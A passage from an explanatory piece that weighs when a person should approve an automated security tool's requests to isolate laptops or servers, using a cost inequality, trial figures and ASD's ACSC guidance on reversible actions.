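Let *p* be the share of the tool's requests that are right, *b* the share of wrong requests that the approver blocks, and *m* the share of right requests that the approver blocks by mistake. With *D* again the cost of a wrongful isolation and *L* the loss that a correct one averts, approval does more good than harm when

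(1 − *p*)*bD* > *pmL*

The trial's figures give *b* = 0.46 and *m* = 0.12. With the earlier invented costs, having a person approve each laptop isolation is worthwhile only if fewer than 4% of the tool's requests are right. For the payment server, the threshold is 61%. Any usable tool would be right more than 4% of the time, but one that handles unfamiliar servers might well be right less than 61% of the time. These numbers are rough because judging an email differs from judging a request to isolate a server, and an approver who knows about planned maintenance could do much better.

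The calculation also treats each mistake as separate. When one faulty rule produces 400 requests, a single refusal prevents 400 wrongful isolations, and disconnecting that many people at once may do more than 400 times the harm of disconnecting one. This is a reason to have a person approve unusual batches and actions on important systems, while the software isolates individual laptops on its own. Limiting approvals to these cases also gives the approver more time for each request and less reason to click automatically. Planting requests that should be refused would show whether the approver is still checking them.

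This arrangement can fit the official advice. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Isolating one laptop does little harm that staff can't undo, whereas disabling the last administrator's account may do more. A person can therefore review the laptop's isolation afterwards, as long as they do so before the timer reconnects it.
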